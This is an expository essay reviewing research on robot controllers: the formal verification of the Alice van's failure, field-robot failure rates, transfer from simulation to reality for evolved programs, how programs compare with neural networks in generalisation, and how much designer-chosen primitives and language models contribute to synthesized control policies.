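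Three parts of the system were involved:

- The path planner generated a series of points for the van to follow.
- The obstacle-avoidance module braked hard if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from its path.
- The steering interface limited how quickly the front wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the mechanism.

When Alice was moving slowly and the planner produced a sharp left turn, the steering limit prevented the van from following it. The van strayed from the path, so the obstacle-avoidance module braked, slowing it further. The planner then produced an even sharper turn, and the cycle repeated.

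The team had tested each component against what Mitra and colleagues call "reasonable-sounding but informal assumptions" about the others. The danger came from a combination of sensible rules, as in the MIT–Cornell collision a little later, though Alice's rules all belonged to one vehicle. That combination had not occurred in thousands of hours of simulation.

### What the Caltech team proved afterwards

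A first analysis appeared a year later in *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2008). Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*. They modelled the controller and the van together as a hybrid automaton, a state machine whose variables also change continuously between steps according to differential equations.

Every Δ seconds, the modelled controller reads the van's position, heading and speed and calculates a steering angle

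φ = −k₁e₁ − k₂e₂,

where e₁ is the van's distance from the path, e₂ is the angle between its heading and the path, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The controller then limits φ to at most δ × v in either direction, where v is the speed. This stands in for the real limit on how quickly the wheels could turn.

Suppose δ is 0.1 radians per metre per second and the van's axles are 3 metres apart. At 4 metres per second, the van's smallest turning radius is about 7 metres. At 1 metre per second, it is about 30 metres, which is far too wide for an ordinary junction.

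Wongpiromsarn and colleagues looked for an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. They illustrate the method with a controller that keeps a number s close to 1. The controller checks s every 0.1 seconds. If s is above 1, the controller makes it fall at a rate of 1 per second, and otherwise it makes s rise at the same rate. Since s can change by only 0.1 between checks, it can rise no higher than 1.1 if it was at 1 or below at the last check, and fall no lower than 0.9 if it was above 1. If s starts between 0.9 and 1.1, it therefore stays there. With a check every 0.2 seconds, the range would widen to between 0.8 and 1.2. This kind of proof thus accounts for the length of the delay, whereas Dongol and colleagues had to assume that there was none.

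Alice's invariant limits the van's distance from the path, its steering angle and its speed. A limit on distance alone would not work, because a van pointing outwards at the edge of the permitted strip would leave it. The team showed that whenever the van reaches one of these limits, its motion keeps it within them. They also showed that the van becomes better aligned as it drives along a straight segment, so a long segment can end in a sharper turn than a short one.

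They concluded that the modelled van never strays more than a fixed distance from its path and that it reaches each successive point. If the planner keeps its paths at least that far from all obstacles, the van doesn't hit any. The proof requires that:

- no turn is too sharp for the length of the segment before it
- the controller runs often enough for the van's top speed
- a new path starts at the van's current position and roughly in its current direction, and the van is not going too fast when the path arrives
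- the brakes come on only above a certain speed, and release before the van slows below it

The last requirement is severe. Suppose the van must always be able to steer by at least 0.2 radians. With δ at 0.1, it must keep moving at 2 metres per second or more. If the controller runs every 0.1 seconds and the brakes slow the van by 5 metres per second each second, the speed in the last requirement is 2.5 metres per second. A van travelling at 5 metres per second may then brake for only half a second. It can never stop, so the theorem does not cover an emergency stop. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say they could extend the method to a path that ends in a stop.

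The model also gives the controller the van's exact position and leaves obstacle detection to other software. As Mitra and colleagues say, it is a corrected model of Alice, so the proof does not apply to the software that failed.

The analysis identified the design flaw precisely. If sharper turns are allowed, braking must be restricted to higher speeds. The team had never calculated this trade-off and had allowed both sharp turns and low-speed braking. Reading the planner or the obstacle-avoidance module line by line would not have revealed the problem, because each did what its designers intended. But the team built the model after the failure had shown which parts to include, and it is hard to know whether they would have picked the same three parts beforehand.

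### How often field robots broke down

All these proofs also depend on working hardware. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) cites a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours for robots in search-and-rescue and military use. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, such a robot has a 51% to 82% chance of completing a four-hour mission.

In *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, Carlson and Murphy (2005) combined ten studies of 15 models of ground robot, including robots used at the World Trade Center after the 2001 attack. In one data set, 13 robots in regular use over two years averaged 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time. Among those used in the field, the physical platform caused 42% of failures and the control system caused 29%. Sensing and all other causes accounted for at most the remaining 29%.

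These figures give a rough upper limit on how much proofs about controllers could have improved the reliability of such robots. If a proof had prevented every control-system failure and nothing else had changed, the mean time between failures would have risen from 8 hours to about 11. Even this overestimates the gain, because a proof about a program's rules doesn't prevent the computer from crashing.

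The comparison has two weaknesses. Robots in collapsed buildings get much rougher treatment than Nilsson's robot did in an office corridor, so the shares may not apply to his. Counting failures also ignores how bad they are. A broken track usually just stops a small robot, while Alice's control failure nearly put a van into moving traffic.

### Whether a proof needs a program

The early proofs partly support the claim that people can verify programmatic policies. Dongol and colleagues used the order of the rules in a T-R program to split one large proof into 13 small ones. That order implies that a rule applies only when none of the earlier conditions hold. When they rewrote the same controller in another formalism and spelled this out each time, they found its purpose harder to understand and could no longer prove properties of its parts separately and then combine the results.

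Alice's steering rule was similarly easy to analyse, because it is one line long with two constants and the team could use algebra. Koza and Rice's box pusher is also a program, but it has 305 parts and nothing about it suggests an easy proof. Brevity and orderly structure seem to have helped more than the fact that the controllers were programs.

Verification does not require a program, either. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies a theorem prover for hybrid systems to a car with a neural controller. Its references include reports from 2022, 2023 and 2024 on a regular competition between tools for verifying neural control systems. A short program is plausibly easier to verify than a large network, but none of the early cases tested this.

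Replacing a neural network with ten lines of readable code simplifies the controller, but the van still has the same inertia and steering, so its motion is as hard to analyze as before. Mitra and colleagues point out that for most realistic models no algorithm can calculate exactly which states the system can reach. In 2013 they thought fully automatic analysis was becoming feasible for systems with linear dynamics and about a dozen continuous variables.

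Proofs about a program can catch some of the failures that matter, though Alice is strong evidence that others lie in the proofs' assumptions. The drone fell because its program was missing a case, and a checker could have found that without any model of physics. Boss's unnecessary U-turn also came from an ordinary bug.

What counts as an assumption also depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the model. The tests of Alice's planner left out the steering limit, but the later proof included it. Mitra and colleagues recommend "open" models, in which the designers of each module must write down everything the rest of the system might do to it. The team's vague expectation about braking then became a formula containing a minimum speed, which an engineer can check in the braking software or monitor while the van is driving.

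A proof about a programmatic policy may not hold for the robot that runs it. For example, proving that a program never commands forward motion when the front sensor reads less than 20 centimetres may not rule out a collision. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 10 centimetres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, and another 12.5 centimetres while braking at 1 metre per second squared. An engineer who includes the delay and braking distance in the model will find that the threshold must be above 22.5 centimetres. Even a larger threshold won't prevent a collision if the sonar fails to detect the wall.

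## Whether controllers worked outside the conditions they were built in

A designer can test a controller only in particular conditions, often in a simulator or a single laboratory, but the robot may have to work elsewhere. In 1992, when researchers were beginning to evolve controllers in simulation, Brooks warned of "a near certainty" that such programs would fail completely on real robots. He argued, in a passage that *Noise and The Reality Gap* by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey quotes at length, that real sensors give at best a rough approximation of what they are supposed to measure, and often something completely different, and that a real robot's movement is very hard to simulate.

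Nilsson's group had less trouble moving from simulator to robot, and its teleo-reactive programs needed very few changes. But people had written those programs, and a person who writes a rule for following a wall is unlikely to make it depend on an unrealistic detail of the simulator. An evolutionary search favours any program that scores well, even if the score depends on such a detail.

### Reynolds's noisy corridors

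Reynolds found that evolution produced brittle corridor-steering programs when every test was identical. For example, if a sensor always read 3.17 metres just before the first bend, a program could score well by turning left at exactly that reading. The same program might miss the bend if the vehicle started a few centimetres to one side.

Reynolds therefore added random errors to the sensor readings and the steering, so that no two tests were the same. A program that relied on one exact reading would usually crash, while one that compared the distances to the two walls would perform almost as well as before. When the sensors pointed in fixed directions, the noisy tests produced robust controllers.

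A perfect score required 64 runs without a collision. With nine fixed sensors, evolution found programs that achieved this. When evolution also had to choose the sensors' directions, the best program scored 98.03%, and a third evolutionary run got stuck at 40%.

Letting evolution aim the sensors makes the search much larger. A program that takes three readings can choose them from nine fixed sensors in 9³ = 729 ways. If each sensor can point in any whole-degree direction, there are 360³ ways, or about 47 million. Still, three runs are too few to show how much the sensors mattered, because genetic programming results also vary by chance from run to run.

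Reynolds remarked that reliability is hard to measure, and one reason is that an unreliable program can get a perfect score by luck. A program with a 5% chance of crashing on each run has a 3.8% chance of completing 64 runs in a row, so if a search tests 1,000 such programs, about 38 will complete all 64. To find out how reliable the winner is, the researcher has to test it again on new runs.

### How much noise a simulator needs

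Jakobi and colleagues investigated how much noise to add to a simulator. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and wheels behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and calculated a calibrated noise level from how far the real values strayed from the equations. If a sensor's readings varied around the predicted value with a standard deviation of 20 units, for example, the simulator would add random errors with the same standard deviation.

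Researchers evolved controllers in simulation with no noise, with the amount observed on the real robot, and with twice that amount, running evolution five times at each noise level for each of two tasks. They then ran the controllers on the real robot and rated how closely its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10. The controllers were small neural networks, but an evolved program could exploit a simulator's errors in the same way.

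| Noise in the simulator | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, seeking a light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As observed | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

One network that evolved without noise circled the simulated room indefinitely by always turning exactly 90°. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90°, so it drifted off this route. The network did not use the sensors on one side, and the robot ended up hitting things.

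Too much noise in the simulator caused a less obvious failure. One network drove the robot towards a light only when the sensors on both sides read strongly enough at the same time. When the robot faced the light directly, each sensor was only just lit, but the simulator's doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings high enough. The real sensors were less noisy, so the robot mostly jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the light.

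These results are good evidence that the amount of noise matters, although the researchers rated the behaviour themselves and had only five controllers for each combination. They thought that the Khepera was probably far easier to simulate than most robots, and that their approach would quickly become less practical as a robot's interactions with its surroundings became more complex. In 1997 Jakobi proposed simplifying simulations by modelling only the features a robot needs for its task and hiding everything else in noise.

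### Evolving programs on real robots

Another way to avoid a simulator's errors is to evolve the program on the robot itself. Nordin and Banzhaf (1995) did this with a Khepera in *Genetic Programming Controlling a Miniature Robot*. Ebner and Zell, in *Evolving a behavior-based control architecture*, say that Nordin and Banzhaf were the first to use genetic programming on a real miniature robot.

Nordin and Banzhaf's programs were lists of machine-code instructions that calculated two motor speeds from eight sensor readings. The score combined "pleasure" for moving fast and straight with "pain" for being near objects. Pilat and Oppacher (2004), in *Robotic Control Using Hierarchical Genetic Programming*, who later adapted the method for a simulated Khepera, used the formula

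10 × (|m₁| + |m₂| − |m₁ − m₂|) − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈),

where m₁ and m₂ are the motor speeds and the s's are sensor readings that rise as objects get closer. If both motors run at 5, the pleasure term is 100. If one runs at 5 and the other at −5, the robot spins on the spot and the term is 0.

The evolved programs learned to avoid obstacles, follow walls and seek light. A later version with a memory of earlier actions learned faster and produced more complex behaviour. Pilat and Oppacher's summary gives no success rates, so the controllers' reliability is unclear.

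Ebner and Zell worked with a much larger service robot, which could do considerable damage if it hit something. In preliminary experiments, the inputs and actions that Koza had used for a simulated wall-following robot produced nothing, so Ebner and Zell simplified the task. They combined the robot's 24 sonars into six main readings, each the shortest distance measured by four of them. The robot moved at a constant 10 centimetres per second, and the program chose only whether to turn left, turn right or go straight.

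They scored each test with the formula

1 − D(1 − √R),

where lower is better. D is the fraction of a five-minute test that the robot survived, and R measures how one-sided its turning was. A robot that survives the whole test and turns equally in both directions scores 0. One that survives by circling in the same direction throughout has an R of 1, so its score is 1, as bad as crashing immediately. A test ended early if a sonar measured less than 40 centimetres or the robot touched something.

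In simulation, Ebner and Zell ran the search 20 times each with one, two and three tests per program, which produced two, six and eight successful programs respectively. The best program had five elements and turned the robot away from whichever side had less room in front. Ebner and Zell did not report trying it on the real robot, which would have directly tested Brooks's warning.

They instead repeated the evolution on the robot, with 75 programs, 50 generations and two tests per program. This took 197 hours spread over two months, so they did it only once. The average survival time rose from 12.9 seconds in the first generation to 196.7 seconds in generation 40. The best program had 457 elements and survived eight of ten further tests. With so few tests, its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 44% to 97%.

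These tests took place in the section of corridor where the program had evolved, so they are evidence of reliability but not of generalization. Ebner and Zell's hand-written programs provide a little more evidence about generalization, though only in simulation. A simple wall follower worked in a large environment but hit a door in a smaller one, even though it had only a few conditions and a clear purpose. A longer program, which first searched for a wall, worked in both.

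### Aircraft controllers on a wheeled robot

In *Evolved Navigation Control for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Barlow and Oh evolved their control programs entirely in simulation because an aircraft can't safely try out thousands of bad programs. The simulated aircraft had to fly to a radar transmitter and circle it, using noisy estimates of the signal's strength and direction. The program chose the bank angle, and an autopilot handled the rest of the flying.

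Each program flew 30 simulated four-hour flights, with the aircraft and the radar in new positions each time. Separate scores measured how quickly the aircraft reached the radar, how closely it circled, how long it flew level, and how often it turned sharply. Barlow and Oh counted a search as successful if it produced a program that met minimum standards on all four scores.

In Barlow and Oh's work, 45 of 50 evolutionary searches succeeded for a stationary radar that transmitted continuously, but only 16 of 50 succeeded for a moving radar that transmitted intermittently. The number rose to 37 when they began with programs evolved for easier radars and increased the difficulty in stages.

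To test the programs on a real machine, they used a small wheeled robot with eight microphones and replaced the radar with a loudspeaker. The microphones could locate the sound only to within about 45°, while the simulated radar receiver was accurate to within 10°. They therefore evolved new programs with the larger error, in line with Jakobi's advice to match the noise to the robot. They ran one of these programs ten times and report that the robot consistently drove to the speaker and circled it.

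This is evidence against Brooks's near certainty, but driving to a loudspeaker is much easier than flying. The arena was about 4 metres by 3, which corresponded to roughly the last nautical mile of a flight. In *Transference of Evolved Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Controllers to a Wheeled Mobile Robot*, Barlow, Mattos and colleagues (2005) left flying a real aircraft to future research.

Barlow and Oh also simulated conditions that had not occurred during evolution. They compared their best evolved program with a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, a standard formula that steers by the target's direction and how quickly that direction is changing. A flight failed if it missed any of the four standards. Each percentage below comes from 50,000 flights.

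| Condition | Evolved program, failures | PD controller, failures |
|---|---|---|
| As during evolution: direction error ±10°, 80 knots, no wind | 7% | 0.04% |
| Direction error ±15° | 10% | 100% |
| Direction error ±25° | 23% | 100% |
| Direction error ±30° | 90% | 100% |
| Speed 50 knots | 7% | 100% |
| Wind of 10 knots | 25% | 0.5% |
| Wind of 20 knots | 67% | 96% |

The PD controller was almost perfect in the conditions for which Barlow and Oh had tuned it, but failed every time when the direction error rose by 5°. The percentages exaggerate how badly it did, because it usually missed a standard by only a small margin. The comparison also favored the evolved program, because Barlow and Oh had selected it from 25,000 candidates and used these same tests in the last step of the selection. They had tuned the PD controller only for the original conditions.

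The researchers also wrote a short, easily understood program by hand, using strategies they had noticed in the evolved ones. It failed on 70% of flights in the original conditions and on 93% with a direction error of ±15°, so borrowing the evolved programs' strategies was not enough to reproduce their performance. The researchers had not optimized the handwritten program, however, so the result doesn't show that readable programs are bad at the task.

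### Programs and neural networks on new race tracks

Unlike these experiments, the studies from 2018 to 2021 compared programs with neural networks, and they concluded that programs generalize better. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the difference often came from how the earlier researchers had trained the networks, so they trained new ones for several of the same tasks.

One task was a racing simulator. In the original study, neural networks drove faster than programs on the tracks used for training but crashed on every new track. Rajabpour and colleagues thought that the programs might have coped with new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. They tested this by changing the networks' reward, which at each moment was

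v × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|),

where v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is its distance from the centre line. The original study set β to 1, and they reduced it to 0.5.

On the centre line, d is 0, so driving faster increases the reward only if tan θ is less than β. With the original reward, this holds as long as the car points within 45° of the track's direction. The cautious reward lowers the limit to about 27°, so it favours slowing down at smaller deviations from the track's direction.

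| Track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:48 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:13 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed after 3,232 m | 2:46 |

Times are in minutes and seconds per lap, and crash distances are averages. Of the 13 cautious networks that learned to complete G-Track-1, 10 could also complete G-Track-2 and 9 could complete E-Road. All four that learned Aalborg could drive both of the other new tracks. On Ruudskogen they were 33 seconds faster than the programs, so they did not need to drive more slowly to finish.

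This is strong evidence that neural networks can generalize to these tracks, but not that they do so as dependably as the programs. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 networks on G-Track-1 and 15 on Aalborg, and most of them never learned to complete even the training track. The results for the original reward come from the three networks in the earlier study, so other differences in training may have contributed to the improvement.

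Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that the programs generalized because the search had failed to find faster ones. Programs that drove the training track at the limit might have crashed on new tracks too. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Limiting what the controller can sense

In Karel's grid world, a program can test only the robot's own square and those next to it. One neural network in the original study received the whole grid, and another received only the local information but had a complicated form of memory. Both did badly when moved from grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 squares to one of 100 × 100.

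Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simpler network with the local information and the robot's last action. The last action is necessary because a robot on a staircase can get the same readings on the way up as on the way down. These are the average scores on the large grid, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Task | Program | Network with whole grid | Network with local view and complex memory | Simple network with local view and last action |
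|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the programs on every task. In the maze, a robot with only a local view can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid can instead learn to associate actions with particular arrangements of squares that may never occur in a larger maze.

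Extra information sometimes helped on the small grids. The network that received the whole grid scored 0.90 on the small version of Harvester, compared with 0.59 for the simple network and 0.45 for the programs, but it scored 0 on the large version. A local view was not enough for success on the large grids, since the network with the complex memory had one and still failed. That network often failed on the small grids too, which suggests that it was harder to train.

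Reynolds had also obtained better results by restricting what a controller could sense. His programs did best when they had nine fixed sensors and could not choose where to look. In his corridor, the restriction probably helped by making a good program easier to find. In Karel's maze, however, the network that saw the whole grid had already learned to solve the small version perfectly, and the local view helped by making the solution work on a larger one.

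Reynolds's noisy tests are closer to the cautious racing reward, because both discouraged controllers that left no margin for error, such as a car that takes every bend at the highest speed the training track allows. His experiments support the idea that inputs and training conditions can determine whether a controller is robust. He compared programs only with other programs, so his results don't show whether programs generalize better than networks.

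### Tasks that need a stack or a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues found one existing task on which programs may have had an advantage. A simulated car had to get out of a parking space, and the gap between the neighbouring cars was smaller in the tests than in training. Programs succeeded in 26% of attempts in training and 16% in the tests, while networks fell from 86% to 18%. The programs' success rate fell less, but the networks still did slightly better in the tests.

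Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. This is weak evidence that programs are better, because even if one in 15 networks could solve every case, a sample of 15 would contain none of them about 36% of the time.

They argue that programs may still have an advantage, and that researchers should look for it in tasks that need structures that are hard for neural networks to learn, such as stacks and queues. Both are lists, but a program always takes the newest item from a stack and the oldest from a queue.

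One example is a maze with corridors two squares wide, where a robot cannot rely on having a wall beside it. Breadth-first search solves such a maze with a queue. It starts with the robot's square, takes the oldest square from the queue, adds that square's unvisited neighbours to the end, and repeats until it reaches the goal. This examines squares in order of their distance from the start, so the first route it finds is the shortest. The same few lines of code work for a maze of any size.

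Rajabpour and colleagues had a language model repeatedly write and revise programs. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, which scored 1.00 on mazes of both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 squares. Neural networks with memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11.

The difference is large, but the program could read the complete map of walls and the goal's position, and it planned the whole route before the robot moved. The networks apparently had only a local view. The test therefore changed the inputs as well as the kind of controller, a problem Rajabpour and colleagues had found in the earlier studies. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the robot can "jump around" between distant squares. A real robot with only a local view would have to drive back to each square before examining its neighbours.

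## How much of a synthesized controller its designers had already supplied

The breadth-first search program started with an advantage over the neural networks because it could read the whole map. Designers give every synthesized controller some help of this kind when they choose its sensors, tests and actions. In the early 1990s, researchers were already arguing about how much of a controller's success came from this help and how much came from the search that produced it.

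### Two ways to learn to push a box

Sridhar Mahadevan and Jonathan Connell, who had earlier programmed Herbert, used reinforcement learning to teach a real robot called Obelix to push boxes. They divided the task into three behaviours: finding a box, pushing it, and getting free when stuck. They gave each behaviour its own reward and test for when to take control, and fixed the order of priority. They also reduced the sensor readings to 18 yes-or-no values, which still left 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible situations.

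Koza and Rice argued that reinforcement learning needed so much computation that it was practical only if people supplied considerable knowledge. They evolved their own box-pushing program using a single score to rate each candidate.

This is a fair point about the structure of the task, because nobody told the genetic search that finding a box and pushing it were separate jobs. It is less convincing about sensing, because Koza and Rice's language contained ready-made tests for "bumped" and "stuck", the same events that two of Obelix's 18 values reported. The genetic search also relied on many thousands of simulated trials, whereas Mahadevan and Connell wanted their method to work on a real robot, so some of the knowledge they supplied made up for having fewer trials.

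### Koza's wall follower and Matarić's

In the same period, Brooks made a similar objection to an earlier program of Koza's, which steered a simulated robot along the walls of an irregular room. In *Evolution of a subsumption architecture that performs a wall following task*, Koza (1994) acknowledges that Maja Matarić had already written such a program by hand. Her robot Toto followed walls using a few simple behaviours.

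Daida, Ampy and colleagues, in *Challenges with Verification, Repeatability, and Meaningful Comparison in Genetic Programming*, set out what Koza gave the search:

| Part of the set-up | Choice |
|---|---|
| Readings | 12 sonar distances, and the shortest of the 12 |
| Fixed distances | The minimum safe distance from a wall, and the preferred distance for following one |
| Actions | Move forward 30 cm, move back 41 cm, turn 30° left, turn 30° right |
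| Functions | "If one number is no greater than another", "do two things in order" |
| Score | How many of the 56 tiles along the walls the robot touched in 400 steps |

Brooks said that Koza had chosen these primitives after studying Matarić's code. He also compared the evolved program's 157 nodes (functions and terminals) with the 942 in Matarić's, six times as many. Ebner and Zell cite a 145-node version from Koza's 1992 book.

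The choice of primitives probably explains part of this gap. Matarić had to work out which distances matter to a robot following a wall, whereas Koza supplied two of them to his search as ready-made primitives. Matarić's program also had to control Toto, a real robot with unreliable sonars, while Koza's simulation did not model errors in sensing or movement, according to *The Simulated Evolution of Robot Perception* (Martin, 2001). Finally, a subsumption program needs code for passing messages between modules, which a single LISP expression does not. The six-to-one ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much more concise evolution made the program.

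### What one word can save

The reading for the shortest of the 12 sonar distances shows how much a single primitive can contribute. Call it *nearest*. A program that turns when anything is too close, and otherwise drives on, needs five elements:

```
(if-no-greater nearest safe-distance turn-left forward)
```

Without *nearest*, the program has to compare each sonar reading with the safe distance in turn:

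```
(if-no-greater sonar-1 safe-distance turn-left
  (if-no-greater sonar-2 safe-distance turn-left
    ... and so on, to sonar-12 ... forward))
```

Each of the 12 tests takes four elements, and the final "forward" brings the total to 49. Both programs make the robot behave identically.

The effect on the search is much larger than the effect on length. Koza's set-up has 19 terminals, so there are 19⁴ = 130,321 ways to fill the four places in the short program. The long program has 37 places and, without *nearest*, 18 terminals to choose from. Even if the sonars can appear in any order, a random choice of terminals would be correct about once in 10³⁸ attempts.

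Evolution does better than random choice because it can keep a program that checks three sonars and later add a fourth. But without *nearest*, it would still have to discover something that Koza's vocabulary supplied at the outset. The five-element program is short partly because that vocabulary included *nearest*.

Ebner and Zell's experiments give a rough idea of how much the search contributes once the primitives are good. With their simplified primitives, 8 of 20 simulated runs succeeded, whereas Koza's original ones had produced nothing. Each run covered 3,750 programs, for a total of 75,000.

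They also generated programs at random in the same vocabulary. None of the first 3,750 succeeded, but continuing to 75,000 produced one that did. Evolution was clearly better than chance, since eight separate evolutionary runs succeeded with the same total number of programs. But the new vocabulary had made the task easy enough that random generation could occasionally solve it.

### The wall follower revisited

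Ross, Daida and colleagues (1996) returned to Koza's problem in *Variations in Evolution of Subsumption Architectures Using Genetic Programming*. Ebner and Zell report that this group considered the problem as a benchmark for evolving robot behaviour and analysed its search space, the set of programs that the search can reach.

Daida and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Michigan, later measured how often the search succeeds by running it 1,200 times with populations of 1,000 programs and up to 57 generations. Only 89 runs, or 7%, produced a program that touched all 56 tiles. At that rate, a researcher would need about 13 runs, and might have to test three-quarters of a million programs, to get one perfect wall follower. The problem was still difficult for the search even with primitives chosen for the task.

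Half of those runs used a good random-number generator and half used a notoriously bad one. The good one produced 37 perfect programs and the bad one 52, a difference that was not statistically significant. Daida and colleagues warned that a careless researcher could have announced it as a 41% improvement from a "new" method.

Repeating Koza's experiment also showed how much work the designers had done beyond listing the primitives. The group had expected to adapt his software in two months, but it ran only on an obsolete workstation. They had to reconstruct the problem from Koza's publications, with Rice's help, and wrote three programs to do it. The simulated sonars alone required 120,000 values. Koza's search did not have to produce any of this, and the node count of the evolved program does not include it.

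### How far evolution had to go

Brooks thought evolved programs could compete with hand coding only if they became "one to two orders of magnitude more complex" than any yet reported. If we take the 157-node wall follower as a starting point, that means roughly 1,600 to 16,000 nodes. He expected that reaching this complexity would require considerable extensions to genetic programming, and stressed that the choice of representation strongly affects how hard a search is.

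In 2001, Martin noted that computers should by then have become about 100 times faster than when Brooks wrote. Using that speedup to date the prediction is slightly optimistic, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A computer 100 times faster can test 100 times as many programs, but it can't necessarily find programs 100 times as long.

Martin's own experiments support this caution. He evolved programs that used a camera image to estimate where the floor ended and the nearest obstacle began. He considered letting them read individual pixels, but expected that even a simple solution would take too long to find. Instead, he studied existing hand-written systems for avoiding obstacles by sight. They all moved a small window along a row or column of the image and repeated a calculation at each position, so he made this step a primitive.

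Even with this, the best result from 10,000 programs over 51 generations, with a limit of 6,000 nodes per program, was at first only slightly better than always giving the same answer. Martin then added a rough hand-written program to the initial population. Evolution reduced its error by a factor of 5.8, and the final program's estimates were off by 2.4 pixels on average.

The successful programs all moved the window vertically, so Martin removed horizontal movement from the language and simplified the primitive. Evolution then produced programs good enough for navigation without a hand-written starting program. He had also changed several smaller things, including the position of the camera, so the narrower language may not be the only reason this worked. The result is still good evidence that designers can supply part of a solution either as a starting program or as a language in which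 the solution is easy to express.

According to Martin, a group at the University of Sussex held that evolution should work with the lowest-level primitives possible, because higher-level ones restrict what it can find. A designer who supplies a vocabulary is assuming that the programs it excludes are mostly bad. In Martin's second language, for example, no program could scan an image sideways, even if that would have worked better.

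Martin's evolved programs worked about as well as existing hand-written ones, and they handled burned-out lights and image distortions that he had not written rules for. So even with human help with the vocabulary, the search still had a substantial amount to find.

### Domain-specific languages now

Programmatic reinforcement learning also depends on its designers' choices. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* describes hand-designed domain-specific languages, each suited to a particular application, as a common way to make the search manageable. Some methods go further and give the search a template with gaps to fill.

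In Karel's language, the test "is the square in front clear?" already combines the robot's position, its direction and the map into one yes-or-no answer. Without this test, a program would need to work out which square is in front and look it up on the map. The short policies that people find easy to read depend on designers having built such tests into the language.

Such tests complicate both the comparisons with neural networks that Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined and comparisons of readability. A fair count of what a reader must understand would include the tests' definitions as well as the program that uses them.

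### Language models as a source of primitives

A language model can write control code in an ordinary programming language such as Python, so nobody has to design a special one. It still relies on human help of another kind, because it has learned from a great deal of code that people wrote.

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, make a useful distinction between a model's own abilities, the tools and programming interfaces that developers provide, and the code that the model writes. Suppose a user asks a robot to put a red block in a bowl, and the model writes:

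```
block = find("red block")
pick_up(block)
put_in(find("bowl"))
```

These three lines are easy to read because *find* does the vision and *pick_up* plans the arm's movement. Nilsson's *amble* was also short because it relied on *clear-path* and *new-point*. The model usefully ordered the steps, but somebody else had solved the harder parts of the task.

The 2025 study mentioned above gave the model much less help of this kind. A user provides a description of the task, some starter code and a function that scores a policy in a simulator. The system then repeats these steps:

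1. It shows the language model two of the best policies so far and asks for an improved version.
2. It replaces every number in the new policy with an adjustable parameter.
3. A numerical search makes random changes to the parameters, tests the policy in the simulator after each change, and keeps the better values. It does this 100 times.
4. The system stores the policies that score well and uses them in later requests.

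The researchers added the numerical search because language models are good at writing plausible code but poor at choosing exact values. They compared scores with and without it on five simulated tasks. Each trial had 1,000 steps, and the maximum score was 1,000:

| Task | State variables | Commands | Score without tuning | Score with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing a pendulum upright | 2 | 1 | 533 | 591 |
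| Catch a ball in a cup | 8 | 2 | 575 | 755 |
| Run on two legs ("Cheetah") | 18 | 6 | 159 | 252 |
| Walk on four legs | 36 | 12 | 62 | 181 |
| Walk backwards (Unitree A1 robot) | 36 | 12 | 34 | 153 |

In the last three tasks, 100 points equal an average speed of one metre per second. Tuning therefore raised the four-legged walker's average speed from about 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second. The searches used a fairly small language model on two graphics cards and took 2 to 10 hours.

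These results are good evidence that separating a program's structure from its numbers helps, especially in the tasks with more variables, but they don't show how much of the structure the model invented. For example, the pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the policy pushes in the direction of motion until the pendulum is within 28° of upright, then switches to a formula that pushes it back towards the top and slows it down. This is a standard solution in control engineering, and the model had probably learned from many versions of it.

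Users also supplied some ordinary control software. The ball-catching policy outputs a position for the cup, and the Cheetah policy outputs joint angles. In both cases, a separate hand-designed controller moves the machine to the requested position, so the short policy is only part of the complete controller.

Some of the code in the policies does nothing. The ball-catching policy tests whether the horizontal distance between the ball and the cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the test is always true. A second test, for the vertical distance, has the same fault. The numerical search set both thresholds, so it may have disabled useful tests in the code the language model wrote.

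The policy for walking on four legs gives another sign of prior knowledge. It labels the 48th sensor reading "torso_upright" and the next six "imu", for inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. These names match the layout of a public benchmark. Either the user's description contained them or the model had learned them from published code, so the search did not have to discover what those readings meant.
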